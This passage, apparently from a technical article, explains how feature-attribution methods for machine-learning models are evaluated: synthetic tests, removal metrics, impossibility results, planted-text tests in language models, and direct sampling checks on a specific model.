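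Complementary dependence still holds here. If there is no smoke and no heat, the alarm is silent whether or not it is muted, so {1, 2} fixes the output at (0, 0, 1). But the property guarantees only that the smallest set there has at most two features, not that it lies inside {1, 2}.

The tie at (1, 1, 0) causes another failure. If a method selects {1, 3} there, (0, 1, 0) fails, and if it selects {2, 3}, (1, 0, 0) fails. A perfect method would therefore pass for six of the eight inputs, or 75%, while a method that always selected smoke would pass for all eight.

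The cube data avoid this problem because, for every feature in a point's answer, the point has a neighbour that differs only in that feature and has the opposite label. Any set that fixes the label must include that feature, or it couldn't distinguish the two points. So a set that fixes the label at a matching point must contain that point's whole answer, and correct selections always pass the check, provided the answer key is right. The alarm has no such neighbour for x₃ at (0, 0, 1), because unmuting the alarm there leaves it silent. The correlation of 0.88 therefore comes from data that suit the check, and it could be much weaker on other data.

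Exact matches are rare in continuous data, but this is less of a problem here because Afchar and colleagues compared the centres of their Gaussian clouds, which often share coordinates by design. In a real table, we could create matches by grouping similar readings into bands, but two patients in the same band may have different risks. If we can run the model, a more direct test is to keep the selected values, change the others and see whether the output changes.

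### Removing features and measuring the output

Many metrics for real data work roughly this way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that identified more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. They also cite several studies that found many widely used metrics to be unreliable, with unstable results across experimental settings.

Two common metrics start from the model's score s(x) and a set R of selected features:

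sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good selection of features should have low sufficiency, meaning that keeping only those features preserves the model's score, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing them lowers it. A third metric, infidelity, measures how badly the attribution scores predict changes in the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the three metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

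A made-up spam filter shows how this happens. It gives a score of 1 to any email containing both "free" and "prize", 0.6 to any other email from an unknown sender, and 0 to the rest. We want to explain the score of an email that contains both words and comes from an unknown sender.

| Selected features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| unknown sender | 0.4 | 0 |
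| "free" | 1 | 0.4 |
| "free" and "prize" | 0 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks the unknown sender above "free", and comprehensiveness reverses that order. The two words together are the smallest set that fixes the score. Sufficiency identifies this set, but comprehensiveness can't distinguish it from "free" alone.

Both metrics also depend on what replaces a removed feature. Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes the information in an image without making the image too unlike the training data. None of the common replacements they tested did both. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted a class when the replacement filled the whole image. They propose generating a replacement image for each model that brings the activations in the model's second-to-last layer close to zero. This balanced the two goals better in their tests, but we still have to choose a replacement.

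An attribution can also score well on these metrics without being a good explanation. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution that can outperform leading methods on existing metrics. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for the Insertion and Deletion curves. A high score for these optimised attributions mainly shows that the optimisation worked, so we would need other evidence that they are correct.

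The same circularity can arise without deliberate optimisation. Value Zeroing scores features by the effect of setting them to zero. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), Value Zeroing should in theory get the best possible Deletion score when Deletion is measured by changes in the predicted probability. The paper instead measures how often the predicted class changes, which may reduce this advantage.

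We can test a metric on pairs of explanations where we know which one is more faithful to the model. The metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing would score 0.5. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this to natural-language explanations, using models edited for the purpose. So even metrics meant for cases where the right answer is unknown need to be tested on some cases where it is known.

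### What attribution scores can't reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, ask whether a user can answer such questions from the attribution scores alone.

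Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its value in x, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one suitable training example is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

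Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model in the class has both. Suppose the user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that falls. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the same for the second. If both must hold for every model in the class, then

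specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so the scores can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

A one-feature example, which isn't from the paper, shows why. A lender's model uses only x, the number of years an applicant has held their job. One applicant has x = 5, and the baseline for Integrated Gradients is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 5 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 5 |
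|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| min(x/2, 6 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the outputs at 5 and 0, so the attribution can't reflect what happens just above 5. It does correctly show that the output depends on the feature somewhere between 0 and 5. An attribution of zero wouldn't show that the output is independent of the feature over that range, because the output can rise and then return to its baseline value.

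The theorem covers the worst case, and trained models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could answer the two kinds of question above. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is a reliable test of whether the output is sensitive to a feature, for sufficiently small changes.

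The problem is less serious for models that are nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that, on smooth models, methods satisfying completeness, sensitivity and linearity give each feature a score of roughly the slope times the feature's distance from its baseline. Their proof also assumes that a small change to the model can't change the scores too much. The possible error in this approximation grows with the model's curvature and disappears if the model is exactly linear.

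Correlated features make attribution harder even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail on some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, if the smoking and prescription columns match, two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one, and no single ranking can be right for both models. This limit applies to rankings meant to cover all the equally good models, so we may still be able to rank the features correctly for one particular model.

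*Sum-of-Parts* complains that Bilodeau and colleagues don't clearly suggest what to do next. That seems a little unfair, because they recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters, we can try random changes to it and see whether any of them moves the output by more than ε. If the output is constant over the range we test, this never gives a false alarm. If it isn't, the worst-case probability of detecting the change after n runs is

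1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change we try and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of about 92%. For ten features that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for narrow questions.

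### Planted text in language models

A tester can plant a relevant passage in a language model's prompt and check whether an attribution method finds it. *TracLLM* (2025) does this with the "needle in a haystack" test. It hides one or more statements in a long context, asks Llama 3.1-8B a question about them, and tries to trace the answer back to the statements. It reports that its method finds them effectively.

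The planted statement is the right answer only if the model used it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common ways to evaluate such attributions. One removes the highest-scoring passages and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. The other checks whether the scores predict the effects of removing different combinations of passages. If the model had already learned the planted fact, removing the statement might have little effect, and a low attribution could be correct. Invented facts are less likely to have been learned already, and removing the planted statement before running the test shows whether the response depends on it.

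Real prompts often contain the same information more than once. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds full or partial copies of retrieved passages to prompts for open models such as GPT-2 and Mistral. It reports that methods that score each passage by its marginal effect fail under this redundancy. For example, removing one of two identical passages may leave the output unchanged, so both could score zero. It also checks whether a method splits the credit among copies or concentrates it on one. Under functional dependence, any one copy may be a correct selection. But someone checking the sources of an answer may want to see every copy, so splitting the credit isn't always a mistake.

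A planted cue can also be a shortcut that the model shouldn't use. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) plants actors' names in film reviews so that the names predict the sentiment label. It intervenes inside the model and finds that some attention heads, components that draw information from other words, respond to the names and change the prediction. It uses these heads to build a new attribution method, which separated the planted names from other words better than the other methods tested. This test favours the new method, which was designed by studying the same shortcut, so a test with a different kind of shortcut would be fairer.

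Grammar can provide known answers without anyone having to plant them in the data. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) tests attributions on subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. But this is a ground truth about English, and in a sentence with several plural nouns, the model may have relied on one that isn't the subject.

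### From synthetic results to a real model

If a method fails a synthetic test, we should first check that the test could have detected a correct attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) discusses this problem for features inside a language model, where a faithfulness score near zero on ordinary text could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the test doesn't work. The paper therefore uses pairs of sentences that differ by one positive or negative word, where the direction of the effect is known. If a test can't detect even that effect, its other results are not good evidence against a method.

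If the test is sound, a failure shows that the method doesn't always find the relevant features. The evidence is strongest when the method was given better information than it would have in practice. In Afchar and colleagues' experiment, for example, SHAP with a mean baseline was given the exact formula and still usually selected the wrong set of features. But a failure on one kind of function doesn't mean the method will fail on every real model. The additive model limited to single features failed on most multi-feature tasks but solved every single-feature one, so using it on a real model would require evidence that the model has few interactions.

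Passing a synthetic test shows that a method can work on functions like those in the test. The sampled Shapley values' accuracy of 74.3% doesn't estimate how often they would be right about a hospital's model, because they used exact conditional probabilities and a threshold tuned on known answers, which the hospital wouldn't have. The hospital's data could also be easier than the cubes. Planting a cue in the hospital's own data and retraining the model would be a closer comparison, but the retrained model wouldn't be the one in use.

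Testing the particular attribution we care about is often better. Suppose a method selects smoking and blood pressure for a patient. We can keep those two values, draw the others at random from patients who share them, and run the model. If 300 independent draws all give the original output, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such draws would change it. This supports the claim that the two features are nearly sufficient for this patient. To check that both are needed, we would repeat the test keeping only one of them at a time. If too few patients match, we have to invent the remaining values, and the result depends on how realistic they are.

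We can test the suspicious postcode from the first section similarly, by swapping postcodes between otherwise unchanged records. If the outputs change, the model uses the postcode, at least on those inputs. If they don't, the model may still use it in combinations of inputs we haven't tried.

These tests measure how the model behaves, not what would help the patient. Lowering the blood pressure value in a record may lower the predicted risk even if lowering the patient's actual blood pressure would have a different effect. Sarpong and Commey point out that we can read attributions as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state.
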